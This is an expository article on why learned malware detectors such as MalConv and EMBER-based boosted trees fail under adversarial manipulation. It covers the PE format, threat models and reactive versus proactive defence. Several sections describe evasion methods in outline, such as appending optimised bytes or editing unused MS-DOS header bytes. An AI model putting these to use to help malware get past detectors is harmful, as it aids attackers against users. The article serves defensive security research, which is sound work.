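# Robustness as a Design Requirement for Learned Malware Detectors

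## What is a learned malware detector, and what does it see in a file?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom or giving a stranger control of a computer. A malware detector is a program that examines a file and labels it harmful or harmless. A learned malware detector does this with a rule derived from examples rather than written by hand. Engineers collect a large set of files already known to be harmful or harmless, and a training algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its output separates the two groups. The model then gives each new file a score, and the detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold.

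Antivirus companies have adopted such models because they can flag files that no analyst has examined. But malware authors can alter their files, and a model may misclassify the altered versions. Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues experimented on one neural network in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) and argued that it may be very hard to build a robust detector that "blindly analyzes the executable bytes", and that designers have to plan for motivated attackers from the start. Judging that argument requires knowing something about what a program file contains and what a model computes from it.

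### Signatures, static detectors and dynamic analysis

Signatures are the oldest method of detecting malware. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, describe a signature as a set of hand-written rules for recognising one small family of malware. The simplest rule is a sequence of bytes, and the scanner raises an alarm wherever the sequence occurs. Rules this specific usually miss new malware, even when it behaves like older malware. Some malware initially evades even antivirus products that combine signatures with heuristics and machine learning. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, collected 6,315 malicious files that initially got past every product on VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 such products. Five or more unrelated products flagged each file on a second scan, at least a month after it first appeared.

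A static detector assesses a program file without running it. Signature scanners and the learned models covered here are both static. Dynamic analysis instead runs the file in isolation, usually inside a virtual machine, and records what it does. Raff and colleagues expect dynamic analysis to be part of any long-term solution, but they list several problems with it. It needs a lot of computation. Some malware can detect an analysis environment and hide its harmful behaviour there. The virtual machine may also differ from the computer that the malware was written for, so that the harmful behaviour never appears. Security products generally keep a static detector even when they have other layers of defence, because it can assess a program before the program does anything.

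No detector can be perfect because virus detection is undecidable, which means no program can take an arbitrary program as input and always finish with a correct answer on whether it is a virus. Cohen (1984) gave a short proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other files only if D answers "not a virus", so either answer would be wrong. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans derives the same result from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Evans takes any program, prevents it from infecting anything itself, and adds an infection step at its end. The combination spreads only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

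The theorem implies that every detector gives a wrong answer, or none, on some program, but not that such programs are common. Cohen pointed out that a scheme can be built to catch any particular virus, although a virus can also be built to get around any particular scheme. He suggested that defenders might tolerate some false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses. Robustness depends on how much work an attacker must do to get one file past one detector, which the theorem does not establish.

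### The parts of a Windows program file

Windows applications and the shared libraries they call are stored in the Portable Executable (PE) format. Pietrek (1994), in *Peering Inside the PE*, compares a PE file to a prefabricated home because a part of Windows called the loader brings it into memory more or less in one piece, then does a little work to connect it to its surroundings.

The file begins with a tiny leftover MS-DOS program, which prints a message that the real program cannot run under MS-DOS and also holds a pointer to the main headers. According to Microsoft's specification of the format (2017), these headers record, among other things, the type of processor, the number of sections, the address of the first instruction to execute, and the positions of several tables that Windows needs. One of those tables lists the imported functions, which the program uses from libraries to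 open files, draw windows or use the network.

The section table follows the headers, with a 40-byte row for each section giving its name, size, position in the file and place in memory. The sections themselves come next and hold the program's content. By convention, .text holds instructions, .data holds variables, .rdata holds constants, and .rsrc holds resources such as icons and menus. Some files have extra bytes after the last section, called the overlay, which play no part in loading (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*).

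The bytes of a PE file therefore differ greatly in how much they matter to the running program. Changing a byte among the instructions can break the program, and so can a wrong value in a header. Other bytes can change almost freely. Section names exist for human readers, and Pietrek remarks in his later MSDN Magazine rewrite of the 1994 article that FOOBAR is as valid a name as .text. Debug information is for the program's developers. Each section's data must fill a whole number of fixed-size units on disk, 512 bytes by default, so there is often filler at the end of a section. The digital certificates that identify a publisher are stored in the file, but the loader does not bring them into memory with the program. The loader also ignores trailing data, but some installers open their own file once they are running and read that data back, so it matters in those files.

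A function-preserving change alters a file without changing what the program does. When an attacker's function-preserving changes cause a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, the changed file is a manipulated sample, which the machine-learning literature calls an adversarial example. The file format always allows such changes. Their effect on a detector's score depends on what the detector computes from the file, and the two main kinds of static detector compute very different things.

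### Reading raw bytes: MalConv

A byte-based detector, also called an end-to-end detector, is a neural network that takes a file's raw bytes as input, without an expert first choosing which properties to measure. The standard example is MalConv, which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. They wanted to avoid the work of parsing malicious files, which often break the format's rules, and they hoped a network would find useful patterns by itself, as networks had done with images and speech.

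1. It takes the first bytes of the file up to a fixed limit, about two million in the original and one million in the version that Kolosnjaji and colleagues tested. Filler brings shorter files up to that length, and the network ignores whatever lies beyond the limit in longer ones.

2. It replaces each byte with a vector of eight numbers, looked up in a table with one row for each of the 256 possible byte values. Training sets the entries of the table. Feeding in the byte values directly would imply that 65 is more like 66 than like 200, which is false of program files, where the meaning of a byte depends on its context.

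3. It cuts the sequence into blocks of 500 bytes and applies 128 pairs of filters to every block. A filter is a weighted sum of the block's 4,000 numbers (500 bytes times eight), and it gives a high value when the block resembles a pattern that the filter acquired in training. The second filter of each pair acts as a gate on the first. If they give the values *a* and *b*, the result for that block is max(0, *a*) × σ(*b*), where σ(*b*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)) lies between 0 and 1. This is a gated convolution.

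4. For each of the 128 pairs it keeps only the largest result found anywhere in the file and discards the rest, together with the position at which it occurred.

5. A final stage combines the 128 surviving numbers into one score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the file is malware. At 0.5 or above, the verdict is "malicious".

The fourth step uses the maximum because a useful pattern may appear anywhere in a PE file, whose contents compilers can arrange in almost any order. The pattern may also appear only once, as when someone inserts a small piece of malicious code into an otherwise normal program. Averaging over two million bytes would obscure it, and Raff and colleagues found that the maximum worked better.

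The drawback is that very little of the file feeds the verdict directly. Each of the 128 numbers comes from a single block, so together they draw on at most 64,000 bytes, about 3% of a two-million-byte input. Raff and colleagues traced these blocks in 224 files and found that around 60% of them lay in the PE header, with the rest spread over code, data and resources. They found this encouraging because an earlier kind of model, built on short byte sequences, had drawn almost all its information from the header. However, the architecture does not mark which bytes the loader uses. A block of instructions and a block of trailing data pass through the same filters and compete for the same maximum, so the network has to learn any difference that matters from its training files.

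### Reading chosen features: EMBER and boosted trees

A feature-based detector works from properties of a file that experts chose to extract. The usual reference point is EMBER, a public dataset that Anderson and Roth (2018) built from 1.1 million Windows files. It contains measurements of the files rather than the files themselves, because copyright prevents the free distribution of most harmless programs. Anderson and Roth also published the code that takes the measurements, and much later work uses it.

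The code turns a file of any size into a fixed-length list of numbers. Five groups of features come from parsing the PE structure. They cover the header fields, the sections, the imported functions, the exported functions, and general facts such as file size. Three more groups need no parsing: a count of how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, statistics on readable text, and a histogram that relates byte values to local entropy. Entropy measures how close to random a stretch of bytes looks, and it is high in compressed or encrypted content.

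A file may import five functions or five hundred, but the detector's list of numbers has a fixed length, so EMBER encodes the function names with feature hashing. A fixed formula assigns every possible name to one of a set number of bins, and the detector receives the contents of the bins. Unrelated names sometimes share a bin, which loses a little information. Imports take up 1,280 of the 2,351 numbers in the first version, 256 for libraries and 1,024 for individual functions, so more than half of the list describes the outside code the program uses. The second version added a group for the data directories, the header entries that locate the tables Windows uses, and *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) gives its total as 2,381. The third version, from Joyce and colleagues, has 2,568, including 88 that record errors and warnings from the parser, which are useful because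 malicious files often fail to parse cleanly.

The model that goes with these features is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a cascade of yes-or-no questions about single features (is this section's entropy above some value?) that ends at a leaf with a number attached. One small tree is a poor detector. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and the training algorithm fits each new tree to the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes. After *m* trees the running total for a file *x* is

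*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + ν*h*ₘ(*x*),

where *h*ₘ is the newest tree and ν is a small constant that keeps any one tree from dominating. The function σ from MalConv's gate turns the last total into a score between 0 and 1. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 leaves each, which comes to fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. Their copy of MalConv had about a million.

Expert features can still depend on inert bytes. File size and byte counts cover the entire file, including trailing data, while the list of imports is more closely related to what the program does. A feature-based detector therefore combines evidence that an attacker could easily change with evidence that is harder to change, but the designer at least knows which features are easy to change.

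### Error rates

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

False alarm rates that look tiny are often too high, because harmless files are so numerous. If a company's detector scans 1,000,000 harmless files a day, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000. If 1,000 malicious files arrive on the same day and the detector catches nearly all of them, roughly one alarm in eleven is genuine at the 1% rate, compared with about half at 0.1%. Raff and colleagues mention that an analyst can need more than ten hours to characterise a single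 file, so a 1% rate is unworkable if people have to follow up the alarms. Joyce and colleagues observe that many detection tasks call for a rate below 0.1%.

On the EMBER test files, Anderson and Roth's boosted trees detected about 93.0% of malware at a false alarm rate under 0.1%, and 98.2% at a rate under 1%. The neural network MalConv detected 92.2% and 97.3% at the same limits. The gap is small, but MalConv took ten days to train on two graphics processors, while the trees took three hours, after 20 hours of feature extraction on a laptop.

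Both sets of figures make the detectors look better than they are. Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as harmless only if none had, and they themselves call the dataset relatively "easy". Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees on their newer data and measured how often the model scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. It did so 99.7% of the time for ordinary malware and 95.4% of the time for the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had at first missed, so it ranked the pair wrongly about fifteen times as often for the missed files. Nobody had selected those files for their effect on this model or altered them to defeat it.

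### Threat models

A detector's error rate on ordinary files is weak evidence of how well it will perform against someone trying to defeat it. Any claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In this field, the attacker nearly always wants a working malicious file to pass as harmless, but what the attacker knows varies more. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model itself, including all its learned numbers, and can calculate which changes to a file would lower its score. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit files and see the resulting scores or, in a stricter version, only the verdicts.

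An attacker's changes to a file can be limited in kind and in amount. The kind is normally restricted to changes that preserve the file's function, since the malware must still work. The limit on the amount is called the change budget. It is the largest change that a test or guarantee allows, usually counted in bytes. Kolosnjaji and colleagues set theirs at 10,000 bytes, all at the end of the file. Ponte and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and replacements that separate the altered file from the original, and their tests range from small edits to the injection of whole megabytes. A detector can perform well at one end of that range and fail at the other, so calling it "robust" has no definite meaning without a stated budget.

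## What does it mean to require robustness by design?

### The 2018 claim and its premises

Kolosnjaji and colleagues end their introduction with three claims. They first say that deploying a robust detector that reads bytes blindly "may be very difficult". They then say that learning algorithms cannot find the hard-to-manipulate information that reliably marks malware unless designers plan for it, either with suitable training examples or by building in knowledge of which bytes an attacker can change. They conclude that robustness against motivated attackers is "a crucial design characteristic". They call their evidence preliminary, but they state the second claim without a hedge, so a single byte-based network that resisted attack after ordinary training would refute it. The first claim could still be true.

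The reasoning behind the claim has roughly this form:

1. The attacker writes the file that the detector judges.
2. Many bytes of the file can change without changing what the program does.
3. Training for average accuracy rewards any pattern that correlates with the label, including patterns that are cheap to change.
4. Attackers have reason to find those patterns and change them.
5. Therefore designers must make robustness a goal from the start.

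All four premises are empirical, so evidence could count against any of them.

The attacker has nearly complete control over the file. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, assume that malware authors fully control the input as long as the malware still works. This premise would not apply to a detector that relied on information the attacker cannot control. Some attackers have less control than others. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that removing an imported function from a file's import list requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its author may not have.

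Attackers would have less freedom to change bytes if most changes broke the program, or if a cleaning step removed the bytes they can safely change before the model read them. Kolosnjaji and colleagues concede that a simple check of the headers can reveal data appended to the end of a file. But Gimenez and colleagues judge that an attacker can shift almost any feature used in static analysis just by adding useless material.

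The premise about training follows from the fact that training counts errors and ignores how easily the bytes behind a prediction can be altered. A telltale pattern in the filler between sections reduces errors on the training files as well as one in the code does. Finding that networks trained only for accuracy ignore the easily altered bytes would be evidence against the premise. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, checked for this in MalConv and a deeper byte-based network, BBDNN, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless files. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from an empty file to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each byte along the way. They then calculated each file part's share of the total.

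| Network and files | Code | Filler between sections | MS-DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| MalConv, harmless | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48% | 41% | 2% |

Code gets the largest share of the response in every row, but filler, which has no function, accounts for up to two fifths. The sample is small, and all the harmless files came from one Windows 11 installation, so the filler's share may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its own programs. A large share also does not prove that changing those bytes would reverse a verdict, which would need to be tested directly.

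Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders often use statistical detectors where attackers gain little by fooling them. Examples include detecting old malware families used by unsophisticated criminals and sorting files that analysts already know are malicious. In these cases the fourth premise, about motive, is weak, and a robustness requirement would achieve little.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that planning for attacks is better than repairing the detector after each one. Kolosnjaji and colleagues do not state this assumption.

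### Two routes to a robust detector

The first route they name is to supply proper training examples. If some filler pattern is common in harmless files and rare in malicious ones, a detector trained in the ordinary way will learn to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. If the designers add correctly labelled malicious files that contain the same pattern, the pattern stops predicting the label and training reduces its weight. But the examples cover only the changes that somebody thought to include.

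The other route is to encode prior knowledge of which bytes an attacker can manipulate. The PE format specification already shows that the loader ignores certain bytes, so a network does not have to learn this from data. Designers can remove those bytes or choose features that are hard to change. Gimenez and colleagues consider two versions. They reject the first, which uses any kind of model but only features that attackers cannot readily alter, because nearly every feature can be altered at least partly. The second combines features that attackers can only increase with a monotonic detector, whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature value rises.

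Prior knowledge can cover changes that nobody has tried yet. It can also be wrong. For example, a detector that discards all trailing data loses the data that some installers read back. The 2018 claim is about detectors that read bytes without such knowledge, so the success of a detector that has it would not contradict the claim.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

The idea is older than the 2018 paper on MalConv, which Biggio and Roli co-wrote. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) set it out for classifiers in general. It starts from a flaw in ordinary testing. Designers usually hold back part of their data and measure accuracy on it, which predicts performance in use only if future data resemble the data already collected. An opponent who studies the classifier breaks this assumption by deliberately making future data different.

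Biggio and colleagues describe the usual result as a reactive arms race. The attacker examines the classifier to find a way around it, and the designer analyses the new samples, then retrains or adds features. In the proactive version, the designer writes a threat model before release, simulates the attacks that follow from it, measures the damage, and makes any necessary fixes. This is security by design, as opposed to security by obscurity, which depends on keeping details of the system secret.

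They tried the procedure on spam filters. They trained two kinds of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes each, from 1,000 to 20,000 words, and all eight filters performed almost equally well on ordinary email. They then simulated a spammer who knew every word's weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words per message. All eight filters failed completely once that limit reached 30 to 50 words, but some declined much faster than others. A logistic regression model with 20,000 words declined most slowly, though the results on ordinary email gave no reason to choose it.

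In a second example, impostors could fool a simulated system that checked both face and fingerprint by faking only one of them. This contradicted the common belief that such a system is safer than either check alone because an impostor must fake both. At a setting that ordinarily accepted 0.1% of impostors, the system accepted 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

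They claim only that the proactive approach slows each step of the arms race by making the attacker spend more time, skill and money. The results depend on the data and on the attacks that the designer thought to simulate. Finding a weakness is a separate problem from building a classifier without it, though they sketch both routes that the 2018 paper names.

### What makes robustness a requirement

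A requirement is a testable condition that a product must meet before release. Nobody had set a robustness requirement for the better spam filter. It happened to be robust, and the next round of training could have removed that robustness without anyone noticing. Designers of byte-based networks have often only hoped that training would teach the network the role of each part of the file. Retraining on the samples from a successful attack patches one known failure, but it doesn't commit the designer to any level of robustness against the next attack.

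A robustness requirement can also force designers to reject the detector that scores best on ordinary data. Biggio and colleagues recommend doing so in a third example, a network intrusion detector that learns from live traffic. One setting was slightly more accurate in normal conditions, but its performance fell sharply once attackers controlled about 1% of the training data. The other setting's performance stayed almost unchanged until attackers controlled more than 30%, so the researchers advise accepting its slightly lower accuracy.

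The exact wording and the tests can vary, but any requirement of this kind has to specify which changes the detector must withstand.

### Why "small changes" does not fit programs

Research on images offers a ready-made answer. An attacker takes a picture *x* that the model classifies correctly and looks for a change δ that does the most damage while staying small:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

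Here *y* is the true label, *L* measures the model's error and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The limit ε is meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. Gimenez and colleagues give an example where this limit makes sense. A fraudulent email shows a bank's logo, and a spam filter checks whether the logo matches the sender's address. The attacker wants the filter to miss the logo but the reader to recognise it, so the change has to be small.

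The victim of malware never looks at its bytes. The altered file must still run and do its harm, but an extra megabyte makes it no less useful to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues therefore class malware as a "payload-constrained" input, meaning that the attacker may submit any file that delivers the payload. They find it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen sample and make only small changes to it. They also doubt the small-change assumption for images, because they searched for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found none.

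Limiting the size of a change is a poor way to define robustness for programs, because the guarantee then covers some files that would no longer run and leaves out working files with large additions at the end. Limiting the attacker's effort would be better, though effort is harder to measure. For instance, adding a section with a ready-made tool takes far less effort than removing an import. A limit in bytes is still useful for comparing experiments, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it.

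### Problem space and feature space

A definition that suits programs must distinguish a program from the detector's description of it. Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) supply the terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, which Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) extended under the same title. The problem space is the set of real objects, in this case program files. The feature space is the set of numerical descriptions that the model takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns each file *z* into its description *x* = φ(*z*).

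An attacker facing a feature-based malware detector may find a list of 2,351 EMBER values that would pass as harmless, yet have no program that produces it. This problem rarely arises with images, because anyone who has the altered pixel values has the altered picture. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack: the attacker must have the means to make the changes, the program must behave as before, it must look plausible, and the changes must survive automatic cleaning such as the removal of dead code.

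Meeting these conditions usually alters more than the attacker intended. If T is the sequence of changes to the file and δ is the intended change to its features, the result is

φ(T(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η,

where η stands for the side-effect features. Adding a call to a library function, for instance, also means adding valid parameters and whatever else the call depends on, and these may show up as features of their own. They can push the score either way, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

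Two theorems connect the spaces. A successful attack on a real file can exist only if some permitted change to its features would get past the model. If such a change exists and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, then a successful attack certainly exists. By the first theorem, a defender who shows that no permitted feature change gets past the model has also shown that no attack on a real file can succeed. The second helps explain why reading raw bytes is risky. A byte-based detector's input is the file itself, cut to a fixed length, so an attacker can set the freely changeable bytes to any value with no side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker with exact control over only some features can limit the search to those features.

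They also showed how misleading it can be to measure robustness in feature space. They tested two detectors for Android apps, one of them hardened by spreading its weight over more features so that an attacker would have to change more of them. The hardened detector was more robust when judged by the number of changed features. But when they used full knowledge of the detectors to add code from harmless apps to real malware, both detectors classified every altered app as harmless, excluding those on which their software failed. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter. The difference between changing features and changing actual programs also affects the choice of training examples, and *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating them by changing the programs.

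Gimenez and colleagues turn these ideas into a definition. Let *M* be the set of transformations that the threat model allows, and write *P* ≼ *P*′ if an attacker can turn program *P* into *P*′ with them. A model *f* with threshold τ is robust if, whenever *P* ≼ *P*′,

*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *f*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ τ.

Under this definition, once the detector flags a program, no transformation in the allowed set *M* can make the detector clear it. The definition does not mention the size of the change. If the designers leave out of *M* a transformation that attackers can use, the detector can satisfy the definition and still fail in use. A detector that flags every file also satisfies the definition, as does one that flags none, so a usable requirement must also limit false alarms and missed malware.

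### Is it cheaper to retrain after each attack?

Detectors need regular retraining anyway because of concept drift, the change over time in what harmless and malicious programs look like. A sceptic could argue that a company may as well wait for attacks, retrain on them, and save the cost of preparing for attacks that never come.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, give this objection its best theoretical support. In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the possible steps of an attack, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. After each attack the defender sees which steps the attacker used and moves some of the budget towards them. Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole system from the beginning and chooses the best fixed allocation. The reactive defender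 allows the attacker an extra average profit of at most

*B*√(ln *E* / 2*T*)

plus a term that shrinks faster, where *B* is the budget, *E* the number of possible steps and *T* the number of attacks so far. With 100 possible steps, the expression comes to about 15% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.5% after 10,000. The reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who has misjudged what attackers want. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) favours anticipation, but a footnote there grants that reactive learning can compete with it in certain abstract models.

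The result assumes that the defender sees the attacks, can move resources without penalty, and can survive each attack. Malware detection fits these assumptions poorly. A missed file raises no alarm, and *ADAPT* (2025), a study of drift in malware detection, warns that delays in obtaining correct labels leave users exposed for long periods. Labelling a new file takes either an expert's analysis or a slow run in isolation, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). One missed file may also ruin a customer by encrypting its records, even though the antivirus company will survive.

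Retraining can also undo earlier gains. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malicious samples a day. Retraining on all the data is impractical at that volume, so companies may update the existing model on recent data instead. In the paper's experiments, detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had caught before such an update. Average accuracy can hide this, because an update that corrects 5% of verdicts and makes another 3% wrong appears as a two-point improvement. Penalizing the model for getting previously correct verdicts wrong reduced the problem by as much as half.

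Still, the expense of retraining is by itself a weak answer to the sceptic, because retraining is getting cheaper. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that, in tests on Android and Windows malware, labelling only 10% of the files gave results close to labelling all of them, provided the system chose which files to label.

A better answer is that it matters who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first. A fixed method of altering files keeps producing the same kind of files, which a model can learn to recognise. But if the method uses the current model, each retraining gives the attacker a new target, and past samples may be little help in recognising future ones. Barth and colleagues deliberately do not model this cycle of attacks and patches. Retraining may therefore be enough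 against malware that changes for reasons unrelated to the detector, or that attackers tuned to an older version of it. The case for requiring robustness by design rests on attackers who can test their files against the version now in use.

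## Why do detectors that read raw bytes fail under manipulation?

Raff and colleagues expected MalConv to take considerably more work to evade than earlier byte-based models. Those models matched exact short sequences, so changing one byte could prevent a match, but MalConv tolerates small differences. Kolosnjaji and colleagues tested MalConv the following year.

### The 2018 experiment

Kolosnjaji and colleagues gathered 9,195 malicious files and 4,000 harmless ones. They trained a copy of MalConv on half of the files and tested it on the rest, repeating this for three different splits. On unaltered files, precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) averaged 92.8%, and the detection rate averaged 84.7%. With that mix of files, the two figures imply a false alarm rate of roughly 15%, which is far too high for a usable product even without an attack.

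In a white-box test, the researchers then added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious test files. With 10,000 bytes added, 60% of the files passed as harmless. Random bytes had little effect, so the extra length alone does not explain the result.

The paper describes the change as less than 1% of the input bytes, where the input is MalConv's window of a million bytes, most of which is filler when the file is short. A change of that size can add up to 10,000 bytes, which is a tenth of the length of a 100,000-byte file.

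Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledge that their small dataset, and an input window half the size of the original's, may have made evasion easier. They also chose only files short enough to leave room in the window, since anything added to a longer file would have fallen outside it. But they attacked the end of the file, and the score responded much more strongly to the first bytes, so they expected changes to those bytes to do more damage.

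### Training on millions of files

A network trained on a few thousand files might fail because it had too little training data. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, tested this by training MalConv on 12.5 million files, 2.2 million of them malicious. They compared it with a copy trained on 8,598 files, to imitate the 2018 experiment, and with a pretrained copy that had used the EMBER dataset. On 3.8 million newer files, the model trained on 12.5 million files was right 89% of the time, and the one trained on 8,598 was right 73% of the time.

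They attacked each copy with 400 malicious files that it had originally detected. Their own version of the 2018 method got no files through. They read the 2018 results as showing success rates of up to 15% for random bytes, but in their own test random bytes also failed completely. Some of the earlier findings therefore looked weaker than first reported.

A different method, which calculates all the added bytes in one step, produced the opposite pattern. With 10,000 added bytes, it got 1% of files past the copy with the least training data, 33% past the EMBER copy and 71% past the copy trained on 12.5 million files, so production-scale data did not make MalConv robust. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a network with more training data learns more about how bytes follow one another, which makes a single calculation a better guide for the attacker.

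The failure to reproduce the 2018 method is hard to interpret. Suciu and colleagues' network marked the empty space after a file with a special symbol, while the 2018 network used the ordinary byte value zero, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, tested a copy of MalConv that also used the special symbol and again found that about 10,000 bytes at the end of a file were quite effective. Coull took part in both studies. The exact success rate evidently depends on the method and on the copy of the network, but several groups have found the weakness.

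### How added content outweighs the original

MalConv keeps only the largest value that each filter finds anywhere in the file. The table shows the effect of this in an invented detector with four patterns. Each pattern has a weight, positive if it suggests malware and negative if it suggests a harmless program. The middle column gives each pattern's best match in the original file, from 0 to 1, and the last column gives its best match in content that an attacker appends.

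| Pattern | Weight | Original file | Added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that encrypts documents | +3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Header typical of malware | +2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Text common in office software | −4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Filler typical of one compiler | −3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The detector multiplies each best match by its weight and adds up the results. For the original file this gives 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 3.3, which the function σ turns into a score of 0.96, clearly malicious. Once bytes are added to the file, the detector uses the larger value in each row. The encrypting code is still there and matches as well as before, but the sum falls to 2.7 + 1.6 − 3.6 − 2.4 = −1.7 and the score to 0.15.

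Random bytes would hardly match any of the four patterns, so their values would fall below the existing maxima and the score would stay at 0.96. Adding content can raise a maximum but never lower one, so the attacker gains only because the detector treats some patterns as evidence that a file is harmless.

The real network has 128 filters and another layer before the final score, but the same thing happens. In 200 malicious files, Suciu and colleagues found that the first half-megabyte supplied 79% of the blocks that survived the maximum. Added content has to displace many of these blocks. Ten thousand bytes make only 20 blocks, but one block can give the largest value for several filters. Suciu and colleagues call the lack of positional information a significant vulnerability.

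Averaging instead of taking the maximum would not restore the lost information. *BYTESHIELD* (Gibert and Manya, 2025) points out that under either method, the effect of added content depends little on where it sits in the file. MalConv was designed to have this property so that it could find malicious code anywhere, but the same property lets content that does nothing affect the result from anywhere in the file.

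### The weight of the header

An attacker can change bytes already in the file as well as add new ones. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) used integrated gradients to examine which existing bytes matter most to MalConv. Perasso and colleagues later applied the same method to two networks.

The code section contributed a good deal to MalConv's decisions, but the main headers contributed more. MalConv also gave weight to the MS-DOS header, counting some bytes towards "malicious" and others towards "harmless". Windows uses only two values in that header, a marker at its start and the pointer to the main headers. The rest is much the same in every program, so it should not help a detector distinguish malware from harmless programs.

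Demetrio and colleagues then changed only the 58 unused bytes of the MS-DOS header, and 52 of 60 malicious files passed as harmless. The 2018 experiment had needed thousands of bytes to reach a lower success rate, which fits its finding that the score responds most strongly to the beginning of the file.

Estimates of the header's influence on the detector vary. Raff and colleagues traced about 60% of MalConv's selected blocks to the PE header, while Perasso and colleagues attributed about half of the response to code and only 5–7% to the MS-DOS header. The studies used different files and different methods of assigning credit, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The evasion test is better evidence of vulnerability because it shows that changing a few dozen bytes can reverse a verdict, even if those bytes contribute little on average.

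This weakness is easy to fix, since a detector can replace the MS-DOS header with a standard one before reading the file, but detectors that read raw bytes remain vulnerable to other changes. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, left headers out of both training and testing. Function-preserving changes to the program code still cut MalConv's detection rate from 80% to 38%.

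### Why training does not correct this

MalConv cannot follow a pointer from the PE header to a table, and from the table to the code that uses it, as a person who knows the format can. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) describes the same limitation in a deeper design with five layers of filters, which Perasso and colleagues call BBDNN. That network recognised the names of imported functions but could not detect whether or where the program used them. Such a network can treat a function name in unused bytes the same way as one in the import table.

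Ordinary training gives the network no reason to ignore bytes that do nothing, as its formula makes plain. Training on *n* files looks for the model *f* that minimises the average error

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is a file, *y*ᵢ its correct label and *L* the size of the error. Every term concerns a file exactly as somebody collected it. No term compares the score of a program with the score of the same program after a change to its filler, so relying on filler carries no penalty.

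The way researchers collect files can also create misleading patterns. In earlier work, Raff and colleagues trained models on harmless files taken mostly from a clean installation of Windows. The models learned to recognise Microsoft files rather than harmless ones, and they did poorly on files from another source. Testing on a second collection reveals this kind of mistake, but it may not reveal reliance on filler, because compilers produce similar filler in both collections.

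Standard remedies for overfitting, which is the learning of accidents in the training data, do not target the problem either. One such remedy, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them, but it does not account for which bytes an attacker can change. When Coull and Gardner trained one version of their network with dropout, its most active filter responded only to padding between sections. This version also did worse on ordinary files than a network trained on less than half as much data.

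### Do manipulated samples fool other detectors?

The white-box experiments assume that the attacker has the model. An attacker without it could train a substitute, alter files until they fool the substitute, and hope that they also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer. If transfer were reliable, keeping a model secret would offer little protection.

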